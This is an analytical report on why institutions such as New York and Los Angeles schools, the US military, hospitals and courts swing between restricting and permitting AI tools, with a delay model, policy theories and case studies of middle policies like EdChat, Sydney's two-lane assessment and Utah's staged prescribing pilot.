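The model below is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its quantities for a real institution. Let *x* be how far a policy is from the balanced level, where neither loosening nor tightening the rules would do any good. A positive *x* means the policy is too permissive, and a negative one means it is too strict. At each review, leaders correct a share *k* of the error they can see, which is the error from *d* reviews ago:

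*x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)*

Suppose *k* is 0.8. With no delay, a policy that starts at 1 moves to 0.2 and then 0.04, and the problem is nearly solved after two reviews. With a delay of one review, and a policy that stood at 1 in both starting periods, the same leaders do much worse:

| Review | Policy now | Error leaders can see | Correction | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
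| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| 4 | −0.76 | −0.6 | +0.48 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.28 | −0.76 | +0.61 | 0.33 |

Leaders do the damage at the second review. The policy is already close to balanced, but they are still looking at the old error, so they repeat the large correction. At the third review the rules are much too strict, and leaders tighten them a little more.

To see how the result depends on *k* when the delay is one review, suppose that each review multiplies *x* by some number λ. Putting that into the equation gives λ² − λ + *k* = 0, so

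*λ = [1 ± √(1 − 4k)] / 2*

If *k* is at most 0.25, λ is an ordinary number between 0 and 1, and the policy settles smoothly. If *k* is above 0.25, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, which in this kind of equation means that the policy swings. Each review then multiplies the size of the swings by √*k*, so they die away if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. When *k* is 0.8, they shrink by about 11 percent per review.

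Longer delays lower both limits. For a delay of *d* reviews, the limit for settling smoothly is *d^d/(d+1)^(d+1)*, which follows from *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009). Matsunaga states in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁−xₙ+Axₙ₋ₖ=0* that the limit for settling at all is *2cos(dπ/(2d+1))*. When the delay grows from one review to two, the first limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.15 and the second from 1 to about 0.62. Leaders who see harm later should therefore react more gently, but officials who regret acting late on phones may be tempted to react harder.

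In the model, leaders never learn from overshooting and all agree on where the balance lies. Real leaders disagree about the balance. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) describes over-reaction as "an objective fact and, at the same time, a matter of interpretation". Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who wanted stronger rules, would give the city's September policy a positive *x*, while Jean-Claude Brizard, who called it a knee-jerk reaction, would give it a negative one.

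### How hidden use lengthens the delay

Suppose a hospital reviews its AI policy once a year. If doctors use chatbots openly, this year's errors can reach next year's review, but if they hide their use, the errors may emerge only through complaints or lawsuits a year later, so the delay grows from one review to two. With *k* still at 0.8, the policy now falls to −1.56 instead of −0.76, then rises to 2.15. A real policy can't be stricter than a total ban or looser than unlimited use, so it would keep moving between those extremes. In population biology, *Stability Region for Logistic Difference Equations* (2015) shows that a steady state can also become unstable as the delay increases.

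When people hide their AI use, leaders also take longer to learn that a rule is too strict. A doctor who is quietly using a chatbot, for example, has little reason to ask for permission. Monitoring can shorten the delay for some kinds of use. Los Angeles can track students who use AI on their own devices while logged in to a district account, as Blume reported, but students can avoid this by logging out.

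In the model, swings happen because information arrives late. If nobody ever traces the harm to AI, leaders have nothing to react to, and a bad policy can stay in place. The patient-safety reports at Veterans Affairs did not mention AI, and the department made no changes to its chat tools until inspectors looked into them.

New York's second reversal fits the delay argument fairly well, because parents complained about AI reading programs the year before the city turned them off. Its first reversal fits badly, because officials dropped the ChatGPT block after four months, before they could have seen much of the harm the block did to students. Courts also fit the argument, since they learn of errors quickly and haven't swung as far as schools. But many judges decide separately, and their changes may cancel each other out however long the delay is. The Pentagon's leaders were worried about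 rivals and, as far as the public record shows, weren't reacting to late evidence of harm.

### Bursts of attention

Leaders react late partly because evidence arrives late, but they may also have had the information for years without using it. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that governments receive more information than they can attend to, so officials focus on one or two indicators and neglect the rest. Errors build up in the neglected areas until nobody can ignore them, and officials then scramble to catch up. They end up "continually underadjusting and then overcorrecting".

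Jones and Baumgartner illustrated the idea with a simulation of five made-up indicators, each with 10,000 random values. When they gave all five equal weight, the distribution of the total was close to a bell curve. Its kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, was 2.94, and a bell curve's is 3. When they gave one indicator 80 percent of the weight and the others 5 percent each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. A government that relied this heavily on one indicator would make many tiny policy changes and a few huge ones, with little in between. Annual changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003 roughly follow this pattern.

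The simulation can't show that officials think this way. If one indicator dominates the total, the total mostly follows that indicator, so the result depends on that indicator being prone to extremes. Parents' complaints may well fit this pattern, with only a few for years and then many at once.

Still, this account fits several of the institutions well. New York's software review concentrated on data privacy, the Pentagon on user counts and Los Angeles on screen time. Attention can also grow faster than the evidence. Taitt's *No AI until high school* quotes Michael Mulgrew, the president of New York's teachers' union, as saying of parents that "all they hear are these horror stories about A.I."

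Jones and Baumgartner also expect less erratic decisions where institutions have efficient ways to correct errors. That fits the courts.

The theory is less helpful on why policy would swing back. It is part of punctuated equilibrium, a larger account in which short bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give the example of American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together, Congress passed a major law, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The institutions created in such a burst often outlast the public's interest and keep the new policy stable.

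Maor and Tosun, in *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response*, read the theory as predicting that governments will oscillate between under-reaction and over-reaction. The two readings are compatible, since a government that ignores a problem for years and then over-reacts has changed policy only once. But New York changed direction twice in under four years, and its first policy lasted four months, so there was no long period of stability to interrupt.

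### Over-reacting on purpose

Officials can also over-react knowingly. In *Policy overreaction* (2012), the political scientist Moshe Maor first explained policies that do too much or come too soon as a result of overconfidence. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019), he argued that leaders who are vulnerable to voters sometimes choose such policies to please the public or look decisive. They may also under-react to avoid blame, which can lead to a deliberate over-reaction later.

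Maor's account is similar to the earlier explanation that officials ban first to avoid blame, but it also explains the order of events in New York. The March 2026 guidance left most decisions about students to teachers, so the city didn't have to make them, and the moratorium came after parents protested. If Maor's account is right, the largest swings should occur where elected leaders control the policy, as they do in New York.

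Los Angeles counts against that prediction, because appointed administrators imposed the ban there on their own authority. They may have been trying to do what they thought the elected board wanted, since it had unanimously approved the screen-time limits. To show that anyone over-reacted on purpose, a researcher would need records of what officials believed the evidence supported at the time.

A deliberate over-reaction isn't always a mistake. Maor argues that disproportionate measures can succeed, and points to the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when central banks may have chosen them deliberately. New York's decision to switch off the AI in dozens of classroom products might have been sensible if testing each one would have taken years, even if some of them helped.

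### Recurring panics over new media

In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. Americans had owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and owned 44 million by 1940. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this episode to introduce a cycle with four stages:

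1. The public becomes worried about a new technology, usually because of its effects on children.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which can win them headlines, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they lack a theory that would carry over what they learned about earlier technologies.
4. Their results come too late to guide policy, and the public moves on to a newer technology.

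Orben also quotes the philosopher David Collingridge on the dilemma behind the delay. When a technology is new, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that controlling it has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". Schools' trouble with Google Search is an example.

New York's moratorium resembles Orben's second stage. Mamdani promised to spend "the next year studying the impacts of this technology", according to the NYC Mayor's Office. The fourth stage suggests that a one-year study risks producing answers too late.

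But Orben's cycle predicts that worry will move to a new technology, as it did from radio to comic books to television, and in schools it came back to AI within four years. The cycle may still hold if AI had changed enough to count as a new technology. In 2023 officials worried about students cheating with ChatGPT, while in 2026 a parent quoted by a campaigner in Axios was upset that a five-year-old "who still believes in the Tooth Fairy" had to interact with chatbots. But the prediction is hard to test if almost any update could count as a new technology.

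Opposition to AI in New York's schools grew between early 2023 and 2026, even though many more parents had used a chatbot by then, which is also hard to reconcile with research on familiarity. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that fears about privacy faded as people got used to portable cameras, drones and wearable devices, and suggests that some concerns about AI may fade too. Parents may apply a different standard to a tool that their young child uses.

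A worry can fit Orben's cycle and still be correct. For example, students in the Turkish experiment did learn less with a plain chatbot. The cycle also concerns children and their media, so it doesn't explain what happened in the military or the courts.

### New leaders, better tools, imitation and learning

Neither of New York's abrupt turns followed a change of leadership, which might have been a simpler explanation for the swings. David Banks was chancellor both when the city blocked ChatGPT and when it embraced it. Mamdani won office on promises about affordability and consumer protection the year before the moratorium, as Education Week noted, and he presented the policy as a defense of families against technology companies. But he was already mayor when the city issued its March guidance.

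Mamdani explained the second turn differently, saying the March guidance "was intended to be the beginning of a conversation". That would make September the planned end of a consultation, not a reversal. The guidance did come with a comment period, but the chancellor later admitted that it had fallen short, which suggests that the plan changed.

New leadership explains more of the swing in the military, where Hegseth turned permission to use AI into an order. But Space Force members already had permission through the NIPRGPT trial, which began under the previous administration.

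The tools also improved between decisions, which could justify changing the rules even if no one had over-reacted. In the model, the balanced level would have moved. For example, GenAI.mil's better data security removed most of the reason for the Space Force's pause. Improvement can also justify tighter rules for students, because a chatbot that answers every algebra problem correctly is more tempting to a 13-year-old who is supposed to be practicing, even though it is also more useful to an engineer.

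Better tools could explain why armed forces and hospitals loosened their rules while schools tightened theirs, and why New York's teachers kept access to AI when younger students lost it. But they don't explain why New York changed its policy between March and September 2026.

Districts may also have copied each other, since they acted in clusters both after ChatGPT's release and in 2026. Los Angeles can't have been copying New York's September announcement, because Los Angeles administrators had already cut off student access. But they may have known what New York was planning, because New York principals had been waiting for the new policy since July.

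A shared cause seems more likely than copying in that case. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reported growing public concern, and a photo caption in *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Klein, 2026) describes New York's moratorium as part of a national movement that also opposes screen time. Parents in both cities were reading the same news. Copying may matter more from now on. Robert Carroll, a state legislator at the announcement, praised New York for "blazing a path" for the whole state, and a district that follows it would be copying a policy that has no results yet.

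The remaining explanation is learning, in which an institution changes its rules because it has found something out. Such changes should follow new evidence and get smaller over time. Western Australia's hospitals and Florida's courts come closest to this pattern. The hospitals kept the safeguards that had worked, and the courts responded to the trouble that conflicting orders had caused.

New York had better evidence for restricting students' use of AI in 2026 than in 2023, including the Turkish and Chinese studies. But Mamdani cited only the lack of independent evidence that AI helps younger students, and that evidence was just as scarce in March. It is also hard to say whether the city's corrections are getting smaller. The 2026 rules exempt teachers and some high school classes, but they cover dozens of products, while the 2023 block covered one.

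### Which cases completed a cycle

Only two of the documented institutions have gone from restriction to permission and back again:

| Institution | What it did | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| New York City schools | Blocked ChatGPT, encouraged it, then barred generative AI through eighth grade | Full cycle |
| Los Angeles schools | Blocked ChatGPT, allowed approved tools from age 13, then blocked generative AI for all students | Full cycle |
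| US Space Force | Paused the use of chatbots, joined a trial, then came under an order to use AI daily | One reversal |
| Perth's public hospitals | Barred chatbots from work with patient data, then gained a way to approve tools | One partial reversal |
| Veterans Affairs | Allowed chat tools, then promised to add checks | No reversal |
| Florida's courts | Replaced local disclosure rules with a duty to verify | No reversal |

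Both full cycles took place in large American school districts at nearly the same times, during the same national argument about screens, so they are closer to one case than two. The evidence that institutions swing repeatedly is therefore strong for those districts but weak for other institutions, though the military and hospitals have had less than four years to swing back.

No single explanation covers every case in the table. Neglected complaints that built up and then suddenly became public best explain why the schools returned to restriction in 2026. New leaders and a product with better data security explain most of the Space Force's reversal, and learning explains most of what happened in Perth and Florida. The delay model adds a reason to expect further swings in schools, where a policy's effects take longest to appear.

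Decisions in New York and Los Angeles in 2027 could help distinguish these explanations. If bursts of attention create lasting institutions, the restrictions should stay in place after parents stop filling public forums. If Orben is right, campaigners will turn to some newer product and schools will quietly stop enforcing the rules. If institutions are learning, they should make narrow changes, such as keeping an AI math tutor that raised scores and dropping one that didn't. The delay model predicts that officials will hear late about students who lost useful help, and will then loosen the rules too far. Researchers would have to write down what counts as "too far" before New York's coalition reports in April, because all of these explanations could be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards.

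## Which middle policies have held, and what they share

Judging middle policies fairly also requires a test set in advance, because any policy can look stable until someone abandons it. Here, a middle policy counts as stable if it has been in force for at least a year and has survived a publicized failure or a change of leadership without being reversed. The year starts when the rule first applies to people, not when officials announce it.

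New York's March 2026 guidance, which lasted about two months, fails this test. But measured results matter too, because a policy that doesn't work can still last if nobody looks for its failures.

| Policy | In force since | What it has survived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia's school chatbot, EdChat | July 2023 in trial schools, October 2025 for other secondary students | A new education minister | Passes |
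| New South Wales's school chatbot, NSWEduChat | Late 2024 for staff, October 2025 for students | No direct test so far | Old enough but untested |
| The University of Sydney's split between supervised and open assessment | Second semester of 2025 | Bad publicity about cheating as it began | Passes narrowly |
| Safeguards for Veterans Affairs' AI note-taker | 2024 | A change of president | Passes, for one tool |
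| The US Air Force's NIPRGPT trial | June 2024 | Closed under new leaders | Fails |
| Utah's AI prescribing pilot | October 2026 | Nothing yet | Too young |

Other promising policies are also too new to count as having held, including New York City's high school pilots and the 2026 court rules in Florida and New York.

### Two Australian school chatbots

South Australia was the only Australian state or territory that didn't ban AI in schools, according to the South Australia Department for Education's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025). The department worked with Microsoft to build EdChat, which uses the same model as ChatGPT but filters inappropriate material and keeps data in Australia. Its chief executive wrote in Teacher magazine that the department wanted to learn alongside students, and it set few rules for use at first. The trial began in eight high schools and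 later added eight more. Schools opened EdChat to different year groups at different times, and by the end of the first year one school had given it only to staff and the graduating class.

All staff gained access to EdChat, the South Australia Department for Education's AI tool, in late 2024, and secondary students outside the trial began to get it in October 2025. Each school consults its community and decides when and how to start. The department's *EdChat* describes one school where teachers give each task a traffic-light colour, with red for work that has to show how well a student can write. If a student types something that triggers the filter, the principal may get an alert, but nobody monitors conversations in real time. At Open Access College, parents can opt their child out at any point.

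The department commissioned an outside review of the first year, which covered 9,766 students and 1,414 educators. Of these, 41 percent of students and 36 percent of educators used EdChat at least once. Figures in the review's appendix (South Australia Department for Education, *EdChat*, 2024) imply about 90,500 student conversations, or roughly 23 for each student who used the tool. About 94 percent of those conversations concerned a school subject.

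An AI model sorted the conversations behind that last figure, and the analysts called the results "indicative only". The categories were also broad enough that a chat about sports, films or comedy could count as schoolwork, as could a request for a finished essay. The figures show that students weren't mostly using EdChat for things other than schoolwork, but not that they learned more with it. In an article published by the teachers' union SSTUWA, researchers who ran a separate survey of about 90 teachers and 700 students reported that teachers felt safer with EdChat than with ChatGPT.

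By the end of March 2026, South Australia had a new education minister, Lucy Hood, according to its Department for Education, and EdChat continued. She belongs to the same party as her predecessor, so the change was a mild test of the policy. The state also kept AI separate from the debate about screens. In the department's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chief executive praised both EdChat and the ban on mobile phones in schools, whereas administrators in Los Angeles used a vote on screen time as the basis for a ban on AI.

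New South Wales barred ChatGPT from state schools in 2023, according to EducationHQ, and then built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat. It tried the chatbot in 16 schools in early 2024 and in 50 the next term, then gave it to all staff. Students from Year 5 (about age ten) up got access on October 14, 2025, according to iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October*. This reversal counts as learning because the state kept most of its old safeguard. Students on school networks can still use only AI tools that the education department has assessed. The department's assessment covers teaching value, according to its *NSWEduChat*, while New York City's software review does not.

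Students can use the chatbot only in a mode that asks them questions and gives guidance instead of direct answers. This resembles the tutor in the Turkish experiment, which avoided the plain chatbot's harm but didn't raise exam scores. According to the NSW Department of Education's *Student use of NSWEduChat*, students should tell their teachers when they have used the chatbot for an assignment, even to summarize notes. The department also keeps a record of every question and answer, which teachers may be able to read, so it doesn't depend entirely on students' honesty.

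The published results are mostly estimates of time saved. EducationHQ reported that some teachers in the trial saved more than an hour a week on lesson resources. Kowal (2025), in *AI Is in Every NSW Public School Classroom*, quoted an official who put the saving at 90 minutes and said half of teachers had used the tool. None of these figures measures the quality of the lessons. The department describes the student mode as "rigorously tested", but the evidence it gives is praise from principals.

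NSWEduChat has not yet had a scandal of its own. The Audit Office of NSW's *Security and privacy of student information* counted 491 suspected breaches of student data from 2023 to 2025, but it covered schools' data systems in general and didn't link the breaches to the chatbot. The state election due in March 2027 could be a better test.

Both states leave many decisions to schools and teachers, and parents in New York attacked the March guidance for doing the same. The Australian policies may have fared better because the departments had first chosen one tool, controlled its data and tried it in a few schools. New York asked parents to trust teachers' judgment about products that the city hadn't evaluated and couldn't list. Australian parents may also have been less worried about AI, but no one has compared the two groups.

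### Sydney's two kinds of assessment

The University of Sydney stopped trying to control AI in students' unsupervised work. From the first semester of 2025, it allowed AI in assignments by default, though teachers could still prohibit it (University of Sydney, 2024). From the second semester, it sorted assessments into two "lanes". Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and students may not use AI unless the course coordinator permits it. In open assessments, students may use AI as long as they acknowledge it.

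The university therefore bans AI only where someone can enforce the ban. It also made the rule easy to find, so students don't have to work out what each teacher thinks about chatbots. Each course outline has a column on AI use, which the curriculum system fills in automatically from the assessment's category, according to the University of Sydney.

This works only if the secure assessments count for enough. Suppose open assignments make up 60 percent of a grade and an exam makes up 40 percent. A student who scores 90 on the assignments with a chatbot's help and 20 on the exam gets 62 overall and passes comfortably, despite having learned very little. A course can prevent this by requiring students to pass the exam as well. The University of Sydney plans its secure assessments mainly across a whole degree, according to its *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*.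 That requires fewer exam rooms and supervisors, but a student could get through several courses before a secure assessment shows how little they have learned.

The university received bad publicity in July 2025, just as the new system was starting, when Harris (2025), in *Sydney University stripped 13 students of their degrees for committing fraud*, reported more than 3,000 breaches of academic integrity in the previous year, including growing misuse of AI. The university went ahead with the system, but the breaches had happened under the old rules, so they were as much an argument for the change as against it. A scandal about a graduate who had passed every secure assessment and still couldn't do the work would be a harder test.

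The number of breaches is also a poor measure of the policy. Acknowledged use of AI in an open assignment is no longer a breach, so the count could fall even if students' behavior didn't change. Comparing students' scores on the same supervised exam before and after the change would be more informative.

In September 2026 the university said it would give students ChatGPT Edu, iTnews reported in *University of Sydney to roll out ChatGPT Edu to students*. It had already permitted AI in open work, but students who could pay for a better chatbot had an advantage.

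### Hospital note-takers and the Joint Commission's guidance

The Department of Veterans Affairs neglected its chat tools but took more care with its Ambient AI Scribe. In 2024, under President Biden's rules, it classed the scribe as a tool that could affect people's rights and safety. The next administration replaced those rules, and in 2025 the department classed the scribe as high-impact, which again required safeguards. VA OIG also found that the scribe had a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns of error. The safeguards remained in place after the change of president, but the scribe was still in its pilot stage when the inspectors finished their work in February 2026.

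VA OIG gave no error rate for the scribe, and neither did Metro South Health in Queensland when it reported the results of its own trial. In a good trial, someone would compare the notes with recordings of the appointments. In the research on AI-drafted notes that VA OIG cited, omissions were more common than inventions, but only 17 percent of omissions were serious, compared with 44 percent of inventions. If both error rates are per sentence, 1,000 sentences would contain about seven serious inventions and six serious omissions. Nearly half of the serious errors would then be omissions, which a reviewer can't see by reading only the finished note.

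In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance with seven elements. VA OIG lists them as formal governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary and blinded reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessments, and staff training. Blinded reporting hides the identities of those involved from the people who study the reports. The guidance is more than a year old, but it is advice, so the stability test applies only to hospitals that adopt it. The Joint Commission accredits Veterans Affairs hospitals, but months after the guidance came out, the department's chat tools still lacked several of the seven elements.

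No American military service is publicly known to have paired chatbot access with both required training and logs that it used to count errors. NIPRGPT came closest because the Air Force planned to collect data from it, but the chatbot closed after 18 months.

### Utah's staged permission

In a Utah pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages.

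| Patients | What a doctor does | What it would mean to find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The error rate is probably below 3 percent |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The error rate is probably below 0.6 percent |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column uses a rule of thumb from statistics. If *n* cases contain no errors, the true error rate is very likely below 3/*n*. The estimates assume the doctor would notice every error, which is optimistic.

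The design matches the amount of checking to what the doctors have learned so far, and it begins with a task where most mistakes would do limited harm. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare problems. If one patient in 1,000 got a dangerous prescription, the doctors would have only a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one such case in the first 500 patients. The weekly sample has the same weakness. A doctor checking 20 prescriptions a week would take about a year on average to find a one-in-1,000 error, but would probably notice within two weeks if a faulty update spoiled 5 percent of prescriptions.

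The number of patients treated is also, by itself, a poor reason to relax the checks. A state that copies this model should decide beforehand at what error rate it would move the AI back to the previous stage. It is too soon to judge the pilot, which is two months old.

### Six parts of a lasting policy

Several of these policies share an approved tool, rules for particular tasks, a named person who answers for the result, and records of use. Blame-free error reporting and a fixed review date are rarer, and the case for them comes mostly from outside these policies. We can't tell from the policies that lasted which of these parts made them last. New York's March guidance collapsed even though it also sorted uses by task and put teachers in charge.

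An approved tool should give people less reason to hide what they do. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, health workers commonly said they used unapproved AI because it worked better or because no approved tool existed. But there is little direct evidence that approved tools displace hidden use. More than half of the students in the EdChat trial never tried it, and they may have used ChatGPT on their phones or no AI at all. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* found that teachers who used a school AI tool called Colleague AI averaged 12 sessions, but most used it lightly. An institution can't tell from its own logs whether hidden use has fallen, because they don't record what people do with other tools. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) acknowledged this limit in its study of a chatbot for engineering students. Anonymous surveys before and after the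 launch would help. The cost is also considerable. A state that runs hundreds of schools can afford to build a chatbot, while a small district has to buy one and accept much of what the supplier offers.

The evidence for rules that vary by task is better. Whether a chatbot helped students learn depended on what they used it for, so a single rule for the whole tool will be wrong for somebody. But task-specific rules take a lot of work to write. Sydney had to reclassify about 25,000 assessments, according to the university network Universitas 21 (2025). At ten minutes each, that would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

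Courts provide the best evidence about naming a person who answers for the result. The duty to verify citations settled who was responsible for false ones, but there is no proof that it made them rarer. Naming a person can also be unfair. A nurse who has to answer for an AI's summary but has no time to check it is mainly there to take the blame. So the institution should also name someone who answers for the tool itself and can switch it off.

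The best evidence for keeping records of use comes from Veterans Affairs, which can't trace the notes damaged by a faulty prompt. But records also put privacy at risk, and the 491 suspected breaches in New South Wales are a warning to any school system that stores children's conversations. Records can even discourage students from using the approved tool. The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* says the chatbot's filter may alert the school to signs of self-harm. That could save a life, but a teenager who knows about it may ask another chatbot a private question at home instead.

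The Joint Commission's guidance supports blame-free reporting. So do experiments in which people lost trust in anyone who disclosed using AI, because fewer people will report mistakes if they suffer for being honest. But removing blame isn't enough if the reporting form has no category for AI, as at Veterans Affairs. Blame-free reporting also lets some careless people escape punishment. An institution can limit this by protecting only those who report promptly and still punishing concealment, much as judges have gone easier on lawyers who admitted their mistakes.

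A fixed review date makes leaders examine a policy before a scandal forces them to. South Australia rightly had its review done before it offered EdChat to all secondary students. But the data ended in June 2024, and the chatbot had changed by the time the department published the findings in September 2025. Reviews also cost money, and campaigners and suppliers can time their lobbying to a known date. Teachers may hesitate to plan lessons around a tool that could disappear. Even so, a fixed date is better than what happened in Los Angeles in 2026, when board members met to review a rule that their staff had already replaced.

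### Whether human review becomes a formality

Most of these policies depend on a person checking what the AI produces, and there are good reasons to doubt that people will. They check a tool less when it is reliable, they miss problems it doesn't flag, and a busy doctor can approve a note in seconds. On this view, a middle policy is still over-trust, even though a person signs off on the output.

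The objection is right about review that nobody checks. The NSW Department of Education expects its staff to "apply professional judgement", but that doesn't show whether they do. No institution whose policy passed the test has published the share of errors its reviewers catch.

An institution can measure that share by planting known errors. Suppose a hospital adds 20 errors to copies of old notes, mixes them in with the reviewers' usual work, and finds that they catch 16. Their catch rate *c* is about 80 percent. If they also corrected 40 real errors that month, the hospital can estimate how many they missed:

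*missed errors = corrected errors × (1 − c) / c*

That gives 40 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 10. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 29. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Even so, the hospital would learn more from a rough number than from a signature on every note.

Usage records allow an even easier check. If a tool gets 2 percent of drafts wrong, the chance that 300 drafts in a row are all correct is about 0.2 percent. A reviewer who has approved 300 without changing anything has almost certainly missed something. That isn't a reason to punish her, since she may have far too many drafts to read.

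Managers can also ask for fewer reviews but make each one thorough. Ten hours spread over 1,000 notes leaves 36 seconds for each. In the same ten hours, reviewers could spend ten minutes comparing each of 60 notes with its recording, which would give the hospital a decent estimate of how often the tool goes wrong. The other 940 would go unchecked, so notes about drug doses or allergies would still need a separate full check.

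Sydney's approach is the strongest because its secure exams don't require anyone to spot AI in an essay. Other institutions can sometimes avoid relying on people to spot problems too, for example by having software look up every citation in a court filing or every drug dose in a prescription. Where they can't, and reviewers don't catch enough of the errors, a middle policy should forbid that use of AI.
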